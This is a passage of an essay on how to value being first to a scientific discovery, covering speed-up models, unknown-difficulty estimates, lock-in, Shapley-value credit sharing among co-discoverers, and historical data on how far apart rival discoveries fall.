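Better evidence comes from discoveries that rivals could not copy. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, who discovered microorganisms in the seventeenth century, kept his lens-making methods secret, and other lens makers took many decades to match his microscopes. Because he kept his methods secret, they still had good reason to keep trying, so the delay is a fairly good measure of how far ahead he was.

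### Alone and ignored

Mendel was more than thirty years ahead of other biologists, but his lead was worth little because they neglected his work. By the time they recognised what he had done, they were making the same discoveries themselves.

Discoveries that nobody else is close to may be especially likely to be ignored, since other researchers may lack the tools to check them or a reason to care. In the 1940s, Barbara McClintock inferred from maize crosses that some genetic elements move around the genome. Most geneticists dismissed the idea until molecular biologists confirmed it in the 1960s and 1970s. Ranking discoveries only by how far ahead they were would put such cases near the top, whether or not anyone used them.

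Even Shannon's theory took time to have an effect. His colleague John Pierce called it "something of a delayed-action bomb". Rioul and Magossi conclude that engineers were first impressed by the capacity formula, the part that others had derived independently. Shannon's counterfactual impact was therefore probably smaller at first than the originality of his theorems suggests. It would have grown over the following years as engineers looked for codes that came close to the limit he had proved.

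### Choosing a problem without knowing the rivals

A researcher has to choose a problem without knowing who else is working on it, though a historian can look for rivals afterwards. Tuller had finished his basic work before he heard of Shannon's. One of Wentworth's readers described publishing a paper that they thought only someone with their odd perspective would write. Within two years, somebody else had independently posted the same idea, with the same figures. Another difficulty is that if everyone followed Wentworth's advice, the most interesting problems would lose their researchers and become good choices again.

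A researcher can still look for signs that others are close to the same discovery. If a new tool or dataset has just made a problem solvable, others have probably noticed. They are less likely to be close to answering a question that few people have thought to ask. Wentworth uses this to explain why Shannon had a longer lead than the inventors of the transistor: several groups could see that a better amplifier would be useful, but hardly anyone suspected that all signals could share one measure of information.

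In alignment, a researcher who finds a neglected question will probably have fewer competitors than one trying to improve a method that several companies already use. But the question may be neglected because it leads nowhere, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether it does. If the researcher answers it, no one may be waiting for the result, and persuading others to use it could take as long as they would have needed to find it themselves.

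## The view that a discovery is worth the time it saves

Wentworth gives short delays little weight, but a delay of a few months can cost many lives if enough people need the result. The speed-up model counts those months at their full value. It says that a discovery's counterfactual value is the value of having it during the gap, plus any later work it brings forward. If a result is worth b a year and appears Δ years before someone else would have produced it, then

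Value of being first = b × Δ

The AI researcher Paul Christiano took this view in an online argument about his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. A critic told him that his work must have made no net difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters a lot, and that in most of science and engineering this is "the main kind of effect that anything has".

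### Lives saved by a few months

80,000 Hours' *Can one person make a difference* applies the formula to David Nalin, a doctor who worked in a refugee camp in 1968. He realised that patients with diarrhoea could replace the fluid they were losing by drinking water with the right amounts of salt and sugar, which is much cheaper than a drip. The treatment has saved about 50 million lives over forty years, or 1.25 million a year. Someone else would no doubt have found it eventually, but if Nalin brought it forward by five months, he saved

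1.25 million × 5/12 ≈ 520,000 lives

The five-month figure is a guess, and 80,000 Hours warns that the answer could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A reader also pointed out that a large team had developed the treatment, so it might have arrived almost as soon without Nalin.

A singleton made twenty years early would save 20,000 lives in total if it saved 1,000 a year. On these figures, Nalin's treatment saved far more. Wentworth would find the singleton more instructive, but someone who wants to save lives should choose the treatment.

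It is easy to use the wrong value of b. 80,000 Hours also considers Karl Landsteiner, whose discovery of blood groups made transfusions much safer. At 10 million lives a year, a lead of two years comes to 20 million lives. But Landsteiner published in 1901, and in the estimate behind these figures, the years of high impact begin in about 1955. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that an earlier discovery might have had little impact, since most of the lives were saved once large numbers of people had medical care.

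How much a two-year lead matters depends on what limits the treatment's spread. Suppose that a treatment takes twenty years to spread, with its use growing steadily until it saves a million lives a year. If doctors start two years earlier and every later stage also happens two years earlier, they save about 100,000 more people in each of those twenty years, or two million altogether. This is b × Δ, where b is the yearly benefit at full use and Δ is the two-year lead. If the spread depends instead on how many hospitals exist, the early discovery helps only the patients whom doctors can treat during those two years. If doctors can save 10,000 people a year at that stage, the lead saves 20,000.

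### Chains and bottlenecks

A discovery can also bring forward the work that builds on it. Suppose a result is worth $1 million a year and arrives two years early. If nothing depends on it, the two years are worth $2 million. But if it is the first of fifty discoveries, each worth as much and dependent on the one before, all fifty arrive two years early, and the gain is $100 million.

The lead may disappear partway along the chain. Suppose the eleventh discovery also needs an instrument that engineers will finish on the same date regardless, and researchers would have to wait for it even without the lead. Then only the first ten discoveries arrive early.

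| Case | Discoveries that arrive two years early | Value of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated result | 1 | $2 million |
| Chain of fifty | 50 | $100 million |
| Chain that waits for an instrument after the tenth | 10 | $20 million |

A shorter wait for the instrument removes only part of the lead. If the instrument is ready one year after the tenth discovery, the remaining forty discoveries still arrive a year early, and the total is $60 million.

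Economists often treat a whole economy as a chain, because new technologies build on old ones. Clancy, in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, supposes that American income per head grows by 2.1% instead of 2% for a single year and then returns to its usual rate. Americans remain 0.1% richer than they would have been, which is about $90 a year each. For 340 million people over the 25 years until the average American retires, this comes to $765 billion. Clancy adds $479 billion for a gain in life expectancy of 1.8 days per person, for a total of about $1.2 trillion. An economy growing at 2% a year takes about eighteen days to grow by 0.1%, so having all its progress eighteen days sooner would be worth roughly $1.2 trillion to the United States.

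Marginal Revolution's *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020) explains a similar calculation by the economists Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers:

Benefit ÷ cost = (g/r) ÷ (x/y)

Here g is the growth rate of output per worker, r is the discount rate for future benefits, and x/y is the share of national income spent on innovation. If a year of innovation permanently raises output by 1.8%, and the discount rate is 5%, the benefit is worth 36% of a year's income. Since innovation costs about 2.7% of income, each dollar returns about $13. This is an average over all innovation, so the return on one more researcher in a crowded field could be much lower.

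The lead may also shrink without any single bottleneck. Davidson (2022), in *Social Returns to Productivity Growth*, argues that extra research this year uses up some of the easier ideas and leaves harder ones for later researchers. In his model, the number of new ideas from one more researcher-year is roughly inversely proportional to the number of researcher-years already worked. The lead from an extra researcher-year therefore shrinks from a hundredth of an idea when the field's total is 100 to a thousandth when the total reaches 1,000. Davidson estimates that new ideas become about five times as hard to find each time productivity doubles. As a result, most of the benefits of today's research come in the first hundred years.

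In *On the value of advancing progress*, Ord (2024) asks what we would gain by moving all of human progress forward by a year, and finds that the answer depends on how humanity ends. If the end comes on a fixed date, for example because of an asteroid, people gain an extra year at whatever standard of living they have reached by then. If progress itself causes the end, for example through a dangerous technology, the end also comes a year earlier, and humanity just loses a year at today's standard of living.

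For most individual researchers, the value of finishing sooner depends on how much later work can then go ahead before something else delays it. A mathematician who proves a lemma that three colleagues are waiting for may bring forward several papers. If the colleagues are also waiting for a grant or a dataset, proving the lemma sooner does not speed up their work.

### How rivals shorten the gap

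A researcher choosing a problem can make a rough estimate of the gap from the number of rivals. Suppose that n other groups are working on it and that each succeeds at a rate of λ a year, regardless of what the others do and how long it has already been trying. With λ = 0.1, a group working alone would need ten years on average. Together the n groups succeed at a rate of nλ, so if you solve the problem today, the average wait until the first of them would have solved it is

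Expected gap = 1/(nλ)

This is what you save if you succeed first. To decide whether to join, you have to compare the average wait without you, 1/(nλ), with the average wait once there are n + 1 equally good groups:

Expected time saved by joining = 1/(nλ) − 1/((n + 1)λ) = 1/(n(n + 1)λ)

| Rivals | Expected gap if you are first | Your chance of being first | Expected time saved by joining |
|---|---|---|---|
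| 1 | 10 years | 1 in 2 | 5 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 1 in 3 | 1.7 years |
| 5 | 2 years | 1 in 6 | 4 months |
| 20 | 6 months | 1 in 21 | 9 days |

The last column is smaller because you may not be first. With twenty rivals, you have a 1 in 21 chance of bringing the result forward by an average of six months, and otherwise you don't bring it forward at all. Someone deciding whether to enter the field would therefore save an average of about nine days, although a researcher who has already succeeded may be right to claim six months.

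More rivals therefore shorten the expected gap between your discovery and the next one, and also make it less likely that you are first. Going from two rivals to twenty reduces the expected saving by a factor of seventy, so each year saved on the crowded problem has to be worth seventy times as much for it to be an equally good choice. Ability helps, but not enough to make up for this. A group that succeeds at twice the rate of each of its twenty rivals can expect to save only about seventeen days.

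The nine-day figure doesn't include the time that rivals save. The twenty-first group can expect to work for about 25 weeks before somebody solves the problem. Because the solution comes nine days sooner on average, each of the twenty rivals also stops nine days sooner, which saves them about 25 weeks in total. The expected amount of work on the problem is ten group-years, however many groups take part. If the rivals use the time they save as well as the twenty-first group would have used its own, the 25 weeks it spends are fully offset, and the nine days are a net gain. This holds only if the rivals hear of the result at once and lose nothing by dropping half-finished work.

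The assumption of independence is harder to defend. It fails if all the groups are waiting for the same tool or share a mistake. If twenty groups learned the same unpromising method from the same textbook, their combined chance of success is closer to that of one group than to that of twenty independent groups, and a newcomer with a different method may save years.

The formula also needs a value for λ, and using an average can underestimate the gap. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy, with λ = 0.19, or hard, with λ = 0.01. The average is still 0.1, but the expected gap with two rivals is 26 years instead of five, because the gap would be fifty years if the problem is hard. The date of the solution is some evidence of how hard the problem was. If you solve it in your first year, it was probably easy, and your rivals would probably have solved it soon after.

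### Problems of unknown difficulty

In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked how to value research on problems such as nuclear fusion, where we may not know even roughly how much work a solution will take. His approach doesn't involve counting rival researchers.

He begins with a simplification. Every problem has a difficulty D, and researchers solve it when their total effort reaches D and not before. If we don't know the order of magnitude of D, Cotton-Barratt suggests treating every doubling of effort as equally likely to bring success. When D lies somewhere between x and y, the chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is

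log(z/x) ÷ log(y/x)

For a problem that will take between 1 and 1,000 researcher-years, there are about ten doublings, so each has about a 10% chance of producing the answer. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 is as promising as going from 400 to 800, which costs forty times as much. If researchers have already put in z without success, the chance that the next unit of effort solves the problem is

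1 ÷ (z × ln(y/z))

Suppose the upper limit is 10,000 researcher-years. After 100 researcher-years without success, the next one has a 1 in 460 chance of success. After 1,000, the chance is about 1 in 2,300.

Given these chances, a year of research will probably not solve the problem. But Cotton-Barratt expects that people will eventually solve most solvable problems, so the main effect of extra research is to bring the solution forward. If people are spending R a year on a problem when they solve it, one extra unit of spending today brings the solution forward by 1/R years. For example, if a problem will be receiving $100 million a year by the time it is solved, an extra $1 million today brings the solution forward by nearly four days. This holds even if there is no chance of a solution this year, because all the effort counts towards D.

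To turn this into a value, Cotton-Barratt assumes that spending grows at a steady rate and that an earlier solution is worth the same in whichever year it comes. The result is approximately

Value of one more unit of research = B × (1/R) × p/ln(y/z)

B is the benefit of having the solution for a year, R now stands for current annual spending, and p is the chance of success by the time total effort reaches y. For fusion, he guesses a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, annual spending of $5 billion, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches a hundred times its current level. With these guesses, each extra dollar is worth about $22.

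Much of this formula's appeal is that the quantity hardest to guess, how much effort success might take, affects the result least. If success might take a million times the effort so far, instead of a hundred times, the value of a dollar falls from $22 to about $7. But if current spending is ten times as high as Cotton-Barratt thought, the value falls by a factor of ten. He notes that his three terms match the scale, neglectedness and tractability that 80,000 Hours and GiveWell use informally to compare causes, and concludes that tractability may matter less than the other two. The exception is a problem that is impossible to solve, or that nobody could solve soon, such as sending people to other stars.

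He thinks that his simplifications will usually make the answer wrong by a factor of two or three at most. One of them is that your arrival in a field doesn't cause other funders to enter or leave it. He also assumes that a solution stays useful, and mentions the exception of breaking a cipher to read a single message. Reading the message a week earlier may be worth everything or nothing, depending on when someone has to act on it. An alignment result that is needed before the first dangerous AI systems arrive would be similar.

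In Cotton-Barratt's account, researchers add to a common total, whereas the rivals in a race each start from nothing. The expected saving can still be the same. If a problem needs ten group-years of work, twenty groups sharing their progress would solve it in six months. A twenty-first group would reduce this to about 25 weeks, a certain saving of nine days. In the race, the extra group also saved nine days on average, but only because it had a small chance of saving months. Most research is probably somewhere between the two. A group that publishes its failures and partial results contributes even when another group gets the answer, but one that keeps them secret, as Newton did with calculus, contributes little unless it finishes first.

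### When the rival's version would have been different

In all these calculations, the rival eventually produces the same thing. Christiano was more careful and said that it matters to do things sooner "and in a different way". If A's method differs from the one B would have published, and people keep using A's method after B's would have appeared, A's impact continues past that date.

The economist W. Brian Arthur described in 1989 how a technology can win because it was ahead early on. In his model, people choose one at a time between two technologies. Some prefer the first and some the second, but each additional user makes a technology more attractive to the next person, since there is more experience to draw on and more compatible equipment. Suppose a person's own preference is worth ten points and every earlier user adds one. Once the first technology is more than ten users ahead, every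 later person chooses it, including those who would have preferred the second. It can get that lead by gaining eleven users before its rival appears.

The standard example of such lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David, an economic historian, argued in 1985 that QWERTY lasted despite better layouts because typists learned the layout offices had, and offices bought the layout typists knew. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for a better layout was poor. If they are right, QWERTY did little harm by lasting, and whoever got it adopted made a lasting difference of little value.

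One of Wentworth's readers used this idea against his view of parades, asking whether electric cars could have taken off before petrol ones if someone else had been leading. Another participant agreed that this should be a way to have a large impact, but wanted historical examples of people who had done it successfully and on purpose. That request is reasonable, because it is easy to say afterwards that an early choice was decisive, when the person who made it may have had no idea which of their choices would last.

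Many British mathematicians kept Newton's notation for calculus, which marks rates of change with dots, for over a century after mathematicians on the Continent had taken up Leibniz's. In the 1810s a group of Cambridge students that included Charles Babbage campaigned for Leibniz's notation, which eventually prevailed. So the form of a discovery can persist for generations, but mathematicians can translate theorems from one notation to another and may eventually decide that it is worth the trouble. A technical standard is harder to change when millions of machines depend on it.

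Being first can also determine who controls a result. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both had papers for a telephone filed at the American patent office on 14 February 1876. Bell got the patent, and his company dominated the American telephone business until its main patents ran out in the 1890s. If Gray had got the patent, a different company might have decided for almost two decades who could have a telephone and at what price. Counting only the time saved leaves out this difference, because it gives no value to the order of two filings on the same day.

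MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, provide a way to put the date and the form of a discovery into one calculation. They divide the value of a state of affairs into its significance, which is its average value per unit of time, and its persistence, which is how long it lasts. Contingency is the share of that duration that we owe to a particular decision or event. Then

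Difference made = significance × persistence × contingency

The speed-up formula is a special case. Suppose a treatment saves 10,000 lives a year, doctors use it for 100 years, and its discoverer found it two years before anyone else would have. Only two of the 100 years depend on the discoverer, so the contingency is 2%, and the discoverer saved 10,000 × 100 × 0.02 = 20,000 lives. The speed-up formula gives the same answer by multiplying 10,000 lives a year by two years.

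We can separate the effect of having a treatment from the effect of having a particular version of it. Suppose that A is one week ahead of B, and that A's version saves 10,100 lives a year where B's would have saved 10,000. Hospitals adopt whichever version comes first and keep it for thirty years. Having a treatment a week earlier saves about 190 lives. Having A's version instead of B's saves 100 more lives a year for thirty years, or about 3,000, and almost all of that gain depends on A. If A's version is worse by the same margin, about 2,800 fewer lives are saved overall because A came first.

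This makes a short lead matter, but often doesn't give researchers a reason to want one. If A cannot tell whose version is better, the 3,000 lives are as likely to be lost as gained, so the expected gain is only the 190. To expect more, A needs some reason to think that B's version would be worse, for example that B's employer will patent it. Some of the argument over RLHF is about whether another version would have been worse, as well as when it would have appeared. MacAskill and his co-authors present the framework as one of several useful ways to estimate such effects, and its answer here depends on the thirty years, which nobody could know in advance.

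When two groups are a week apart, comparing drafts may do more good than racing. In this example, delaying publication by a month to agree on the better version would lead to about 800 deaths but could save 3,000 lives.

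## The view that co-discoverers share the credit

If A and B independently solve a problem on the same day, the speed-up model gives neither of them any impact for bringing the solution forward. Either one alone would have produced it that day, but if neither had worked on it, the world might have waited decades. If two people instead each supply a part that nobody else could have supplied, each can claim the whole discovery, and their claims add up to twice its value.

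Each researcher's counterfactual impact comes from a separate comparison, so the impacts need not add up to any particular total. Still, it seems strange that Newton and Leibniz should together get no credit for calculus, and some people would rather divide the credit.

### Parfit's shooters and miners

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed overdetermined outcomes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a chapter on mistakes in moral mathematics. In one case, X and Y shoot him at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him, so neither shot makes a difference given the other. Parfit accepted that neither person harms him individually, but held that they harm him together. Sempere (2020), in *Shapley Values II*, quotes the principle behind this answer, that an act can be wrong even if it harms nobody by itself, provided that it and certain other acts together cause harm. The same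 reasoning applies to benefits, so Newton and Leibniz together gave the world calculus even if neither made a difference individually.

Parfit did not divide the harm or benefit into shares, and he gave two examples of how shares can mislead. In the first, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people must stand on a platform to lift them out. Three are ready, and you could be the fourth. If you leave, a fifth person will take your place, and you can save ten other people on your own. If you count a quarter of the miners as your share, staying looks better, because you would be credited with 25 lives instead of ten. But if you stay, the ten die needlessly, since the miners would have been saved without you.

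In the other example, nobody can replace you on the platform, and you could save fifty people elsewhere. On the shared-credit view you should leave, because fifty is more than your share of 25, but then a hundred miners die. Asking what difference you would make gives the right answer in both cases. A researcher who is sure that a rival will solve a problem this month is in much the same position as the person with a replacement.

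### Averaging over every order

Sempere proposes a more sophisticated way to divide the credit, the Shapley value, which the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. According to *Shapley values an introductory example*, it is a weighted average of what a player contributes to each possible combination of players. One way to calculate it is to imagine the players joining one at a time, note how much each adds on joining, and average over every possible order. With two players,

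Shapley value of A = ½ × v(A) + ½ × (v(A and B) − v(B))

Here v is the value the people in brackets would produce without anyone else. In half of the orders A joins first and adds v(A), and in the other half A joins after B. If calculus is worth V, then Newton alone, Leibniz alone and the two together would all have produced V. Each man adds V if he joins first and nothing if he joins second, so Sempere gives them half of V each. Two people who could have produced nothing without each other also get half each, because whoever joins second adds all the value.

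The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Players who contribute equally to every combination get equal shares.
- If two separate projects are treated as one, each person's share is the sum of their shares in the two.
- Someone who never adds anything gets nothing.

The last condition can't be derived from the others, although Sempere says it can. Dividing everything equally among all players, including people who contributed nothing, meets the first three conditions but not the last.

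These conditions also show how to divide the credit when one discoverer is ahead of the others. Suppose that a result is worth $1 million a year for fifty years. A has it now, B would have had it in two years, and C would have had it in twelve. Only A could have provided the first two years of benefits, so A gets all $2 million. Either A or B could have provided the next ten years, so they get $5 million each. All three share the remaining $38 million equally. In total, A gets about $19.7 million, B $17.7 million and C $12.7 million. The speed-up model gives A $2 million and the others nothing.

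C gets $12.7 million even if C gave up after reading A's paper and never finished anything. The same thing happens in Sempere's own example of a job vacancy. If an organisation has three qualified applicants for a post that produces 100 units of value, it gets 75 units of credit and each applicant gets 8.3, including the two it rejects. One reader objected that people would then constantly get credit for things they merely could have done. Leaving C out avoids this but gives A and B $6.3 million more each, so the answer depends on whom one counts.

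Each share of the credit also depends on whether one counts people or teams. Suppose that a lone researcher and a two-person laboratory make the same discovery, and that neither member of the laboratory could have done it without the other. If the laboratory counts as one player, it gets half the credit. If its members count separately, the lone researcher adds nothing only when joining last, which happens in a third of the possible joining orders. The lone researcher therefore gets two thirds of the credit, and the laboratory's members get one third between them.

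### Does a larger share mean a larger total?

Sempere also makes the stronger claim that if everyone chooses whatever gives them the most Shapley value per unit of cost, they will together achieve as much as possible. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to give. They can jointly fund a project worth 15 units, or each fund a separate project worth 10. If each expects the other to support the joint project, each can add 15 units by supporting it too, or 10 by funding a separate project. Both support the joint project, and the total is 15. The joint project would give each of them a Shapley value of only 7.5, so if they went by Shapley value, they would fund the separate projects, for a total of 20.

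His general argument is an informal proof. He treats each dollar as a player and says that the projects with the highest Shapley value per dollar will get funded first, which maximises the total.

An invented example with two researchers gives a different result. Problem P is worth 100 if anyone solves it, and problem Q is worth 30. Each researcher has time for one problem and is certain to solve the one they choose.

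| Choice | Total value | Shapley credit | Difference each makes, given the other's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work on P | 100 | 50 and 50 | 0 and 0 |
| One on P, one on Q | 130 | 100 and 30 | 100 and 30 |
| Both work on Q | 30 | 15 and 15 | 0 and 0 |

If both researchers are working on P, moving to Q would cut a researcher's credit from 50 to 30, so both stay and nobody solves Q. Dividing by cost doesn't change this, because the costs are equal. By counterfactual reasoning, each should move, since each adds nothing on P and would add 30 on Q. This is good advice if only one of them follows it, but if both do, the total falls to 30.

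Sempere could reply that the table miscalculates credit, because someone working on Q could still have solved P. He takes such options into account when he applies the Shapley value to Parfit's miners. If you have a replacement, you add ten lives by joining first, second or third, and a hundred by joining fourth. If you join fifth, you add ten by saving the other people or nothing by staying with the miners. The average is 28 if you leave and 26 if you stay, so the rule correctly favors leaving. It also gives the right answer when nobody can replace you. A later commenter was therefore wrong to say that Shapley values lead people astray in these two cases, at least if they are calculated Sempere's way.

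Applied to P and Q, this method gives each researcher 65 if they split up and 50 if both work on P, so by this method one of them should move. But only the combined total differs between the two calculations, so each researcher's Shapley value rises by a fixed fraction of any increase in that total, half with two players and a fifth with five. Comparing the totals directly would give the same answer, and either way you would have to predict what the other researcher will do.

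Toby Ord raised a related problem in a comment that Sempere quotes. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 to the joint project. Alice can now add 15 by joining him or 10 by going elsewhere, but a simple use of Shapley values still favours going elsewhere. Ord suggests sharing credit only among people whose decisions are still open, and treating everyone else's decisions as fixed. Sempere answered that this would let Bob manipulate Alice by committing early to his favourite charity. That is a real danger if Bob expects Alice to respond, but once he has paid, she still adds more by joining him.

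### Credit and choice

In the comments on *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, a post by David Manheim, one critic argues that Shapley values are a way to assign credit and that people shouldn't use them to decide what to do. People might want to divide credit to award a prize, reward effort or judge a researcher's record. A prize committee can reasonably give Newton and Leibniz half the credit each, since it doesn't want to discourage people from working on important problems that somebody else might solve. That doesn't mean a third mathematician should start working on calculus to get a third of the credit.

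The rule has critics even as a way of assigning credit. One of Wentworth's readers called it arbitrary, asked why every combination of people should count as it does, and doubted that there was any correct notion of credit. Another reader replied that averaging removes the effect of who happened to join first.

The weights do follow from the four conditions, but only because one of them requires treating players alike. Fisher makes this point in *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, about a method that uses Shapley values to explain machine-learning predictions. Without that condition, one could use outside knowledge, such as the order in which people usually measure the variables, to give some orders more weight. With discoveries, one could put all the weight on the actual order. Leibniz would then get all the credit if that means the order of publication,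 and Newton would if it means the order of private discovery. Equal weights avoid their quarrel over priority, which is attractive if one thinks priority was mostly luck but unfair if one thinks Newton earned it.

Sharing seems more natural when the outcome is bad. Sempere imagines ten people who each reproduce and release GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI at first held back for fear of misuse. If the first release does all the damage, worth −10 million units, each of the ten can say that the other nine would have caused it anyway. The Shapley value assigns −1 million to each. One of Wentworth's readers takes a similar view of AI companies that excuse risky work by saying their competitors would do it. The reader would blame each company more if there were three leading companies than if there were several hundred, which is also what equal shares imply. But these shares don't measure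 how much safer the world would be if one company stopped. That may be a lot if its example makes regulation easier, or a little if its rivals carry on.

### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

Manheim argues in his post that counterfactual reasoning makes people less cooperative. His example is the COVID-19 vaccines from Oxford–AstraZeneca, Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna. Once all three had succeeded, each seemed to have added little, because the other two would have existed anyway. He then supposes that each team had an independent 50% chance of success. The chance that a given team is the only one to succeed is then 12.5%. These chances add up to 37.5% across the three teams, but the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%.

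He worries that this can stop useful work. If a vaccine is worth three times the cost of an attempt, an attempt is worthwhile only if it has at least a one in three chance of making the difference. Each team calculates that its chance is only 12.5% and gives up, so there is no vaccine. One commenter replied that the 12.5% assumes that the other two teams will definitely try. If neither does, the chance is 50%, which is enough. On these numbers the best plan is for exactly one team to go ahead, since a second would raise the chance of a vaccine by only 25 percentage points. The hard part is agreeing on which team. The commenter's solution for three teams with the same goals was "to just talk to each other".

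Shapley values can also lead too many groups to attempt a problem. In another version from the same exchange, a solution is worth 8 units, each attempt costs 2, and each of three groups again has a 50% chance. The expected net gain is 2 if one or two groups try, but only 1 if all three do. Each group's Shapley value is then a third of a unit. Because this is positive, all three go ahead, even though the third attempt costs 2 units and adds only 1 in expected value. A reply in the thread says that a positive value shows only that taking part beats doing nothing, and that the groups should also consider other uses of their money. But here the third group should stay out even if it has no other use for its money.

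Manheim had called Shapley values indisputably correct for such situations, but eventually agreed that they were "the wrong tool". He did not accept his critics' alternative of modeling counterfactuals better, because it doesn't explain how people should cooperate. He pointed to philosophers such as Donald Regan, whose *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) argues that people should find out who else is willing to cooperate, then do their part in the best plan open to that group, given what people outside it will do.

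Cooperating is harder with someone you can't talk to. Suppose the two researchers choosing between P and Q have never met but have the same training and read the same career advice. If one reasons that the other will work on P and so moves to Q, the other will probably do the same. The reader who doubted there was a correct notion of credit preferred to start from evidential or updateless decision theory. Under evidential decision theory, your own choice is evidence of what similar people will choose. Under updateless decision theory, you follow the policy you would have wanted to adopt in advance. Either way, the question becomes which rule would work best if both researchers followed it.

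A rule that simply names a problem sends both of them to the same one, so the best it can do is 100. They do better if each chooses at random. If each works on P with probability p,

Expected total = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)²) + 30 × (1 − p²)

The expected total is highest, at about 107, when p is 10/13, or about 77%. Ordinary counterfactual reasoning agrees with this rule if you correctly forecast the other researcher's choice. If they have a 77% chance of choosing P, you can expect to add about 23 units by choosing either P (100 × 3/13) or Q (30 × 10/13), so you have no reason to prefer one over the other.

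Real researchers differ in skill and taste, so they often don't need dice to choose different problems. If two researchers both know which of them is more familiar with the methods Q requires, they can split up without communicating. One supporter of this general approach suspected that very few people's decisions are linked closely enough for the theory to matter. That may be right for two strangers in different fields, but it is less convincing for a few hundred people who follow the same advice about which problems are neglected.

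### Telling rivals what you are working on

If the two researchers talk, one takes P, the other takes Q, and the total is 130, which is 23 units more than the best random rule would produce on average. But even without talking, ten researchers who choose between P and Q at random with the best odds will almost certainly solve both, and talking would raise their expected total by only about 0.1. Still, eight of them will have duplicated somebody else's work, so talking is useful if they could have solved other problems instead.

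Even after talking, both researchers will want P if solving it brings fame, unless they care only about the total. Shapley values may be useful here after all, as a way to divide the rewards of an agreement. Each researcher could solve P alone, so the rule gives each 65 of the 130 units. If the one who solves P passes on 35 of the resulting 100, for example by sharing a prize or a grant, neither loses by taking Q. They have to agree on this beforehand, because whoever solves P has little reason to share afterwards.

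An announcement can also do harm if a slower researcher makes it. Suppose a researcher who needs five years to solve P claims it first, and a rival who could solve it in one year moves to Q. The world then gets the solution to P four years late. It would help if researchers announced how far they had got as well as what they were working on, and if claims lapsed after an agreed period without progress. But a researcher who fears being beaten will be reluctant to reveal that much, and a rival who hears the details may no longer be working independently.

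Researchers can most easily agree to divide up a problem when they all know its parts. The laboratories of the Human Genome Project could divide up the chromosomes because they had a complete list of them. In a young field, researchers may not know that they are working on the same problem until they compare drafts, since each may have given it a different name.

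## How far apart rival discoveries fall

Any estimate of the time a discovery saves depends on how far apart in time rivals would make it. Most studies of multiple discovery help little, because they count how many people made a discovery without estimating when the next person would have made it.

### Counting discoverers

Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber examined 264 multiples. Two people or groups had made the discovery in 179 of them, three in 51, and between four and nine in the other 34. According to Li and colleagues, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later identified 1,434 multiples in a decade of searching by hand.

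Simonton thought that luck explained much of the pattern. The historian Derek de Solla Price had compared scientists to a thousand blindfolded people who each reach at random for one of a thousand apples on a tree. About 368 apples get one hand, 264 get two or more, and 368 get none. If each possible discovery has μ discoverers on average, and one person's success doesn't affect another's, the number of discoverers follows a Poisson distribution:

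Chance of exactly k discoverers = e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!

Merton's figures allow a rough test. In a Poisson distribution, the ratio of triplets to doublets is μ/3, so 51 triplets and 179 doublets imply that μ is about 0.85.

| Discoverers | Merton's multiples | Poisson distribution with μ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 179 |
| 3 | 51 | 51 |
| 4 | 17 | 11 |
| 5 or more | 17 | 2 |

If μ is 0.85, the model predicts that 43% of possible discoveries are never made, which hardly fits Merton's view that discoveries are inevitable. But the model predicts far too few of the largest multiples.

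Li and colleagues found a similar excess in citation data. They took 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 that had at least 100 citations and scored highly for disruption, meaning that later authors tended to cite them without citing the work they built on. They treated papers with the same most-cited reference as multiples. Their examples include Church's 1936 paper and Turing's 1937 paper, which both reformulated results by Kurt Gödel. Many more large groups of papers shared a reference than expected under a Poisson distribution.

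Sharing a main reference is weak evidence that two papers made the same discovery. A highly disruptive paper and its main reference belong to the same field 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% by chance, but some of these fields are as broad as molecular biology. Still, Li and colleagues found the same long tail in Merton's and Simonton's lists and in a database of proteins. A natural explanation is that μ varies from problem to problem. If a few problems attract many researchers and most attract almost none, a researcher can learn little about her own problem from the average.

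These counts don't show how far apart the discoveries were, since a doublet may be two papers published in the same week or decades apart. Simonton later summarised the dates in Merton's collection and found that only about a fifth of the multiples fell within a single year, while about a third were spread over ten years or more.

Newer searches often find only short gaps between rival discoveries because they compare only papers published close together. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, trained a model on citations between physics papers. The model placed two papers close together if later researchers used them in similar ways. They picked out the closest pairs published in the same year, so the search would have missed a rival who was eighteen months behind. Among these pairs, they checked the 80 papers that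 had more than 300 citations and judged 64 to be simultaneous discoveries. In 30 of those cases, the same authors had spread one discovery over several papers, which left 34 that were independent.

Clancy describes a similar count in evolutionary biology, based on new technical terms. Of 3,488 terms that authors used again in a later year, 197, or 5.6%, first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. He thinks this figure probably overstates independent discovery, since the same author may have written both papers.

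### Races to solve a protein

The best evidence with dates comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the Protein Data Bank, an archive where researchers must deposit a structure before a journal will publish it. The structure stays secret until it is released with the paper, usually two to six months later. If team B deposits its structure before team A's is released, B must have finished its work without seeing A's structure.

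Hill and Stein found 1,611 races of this kind between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. On average, the losing team's structure came out 0.36 years (a little over four months) after the winner's.

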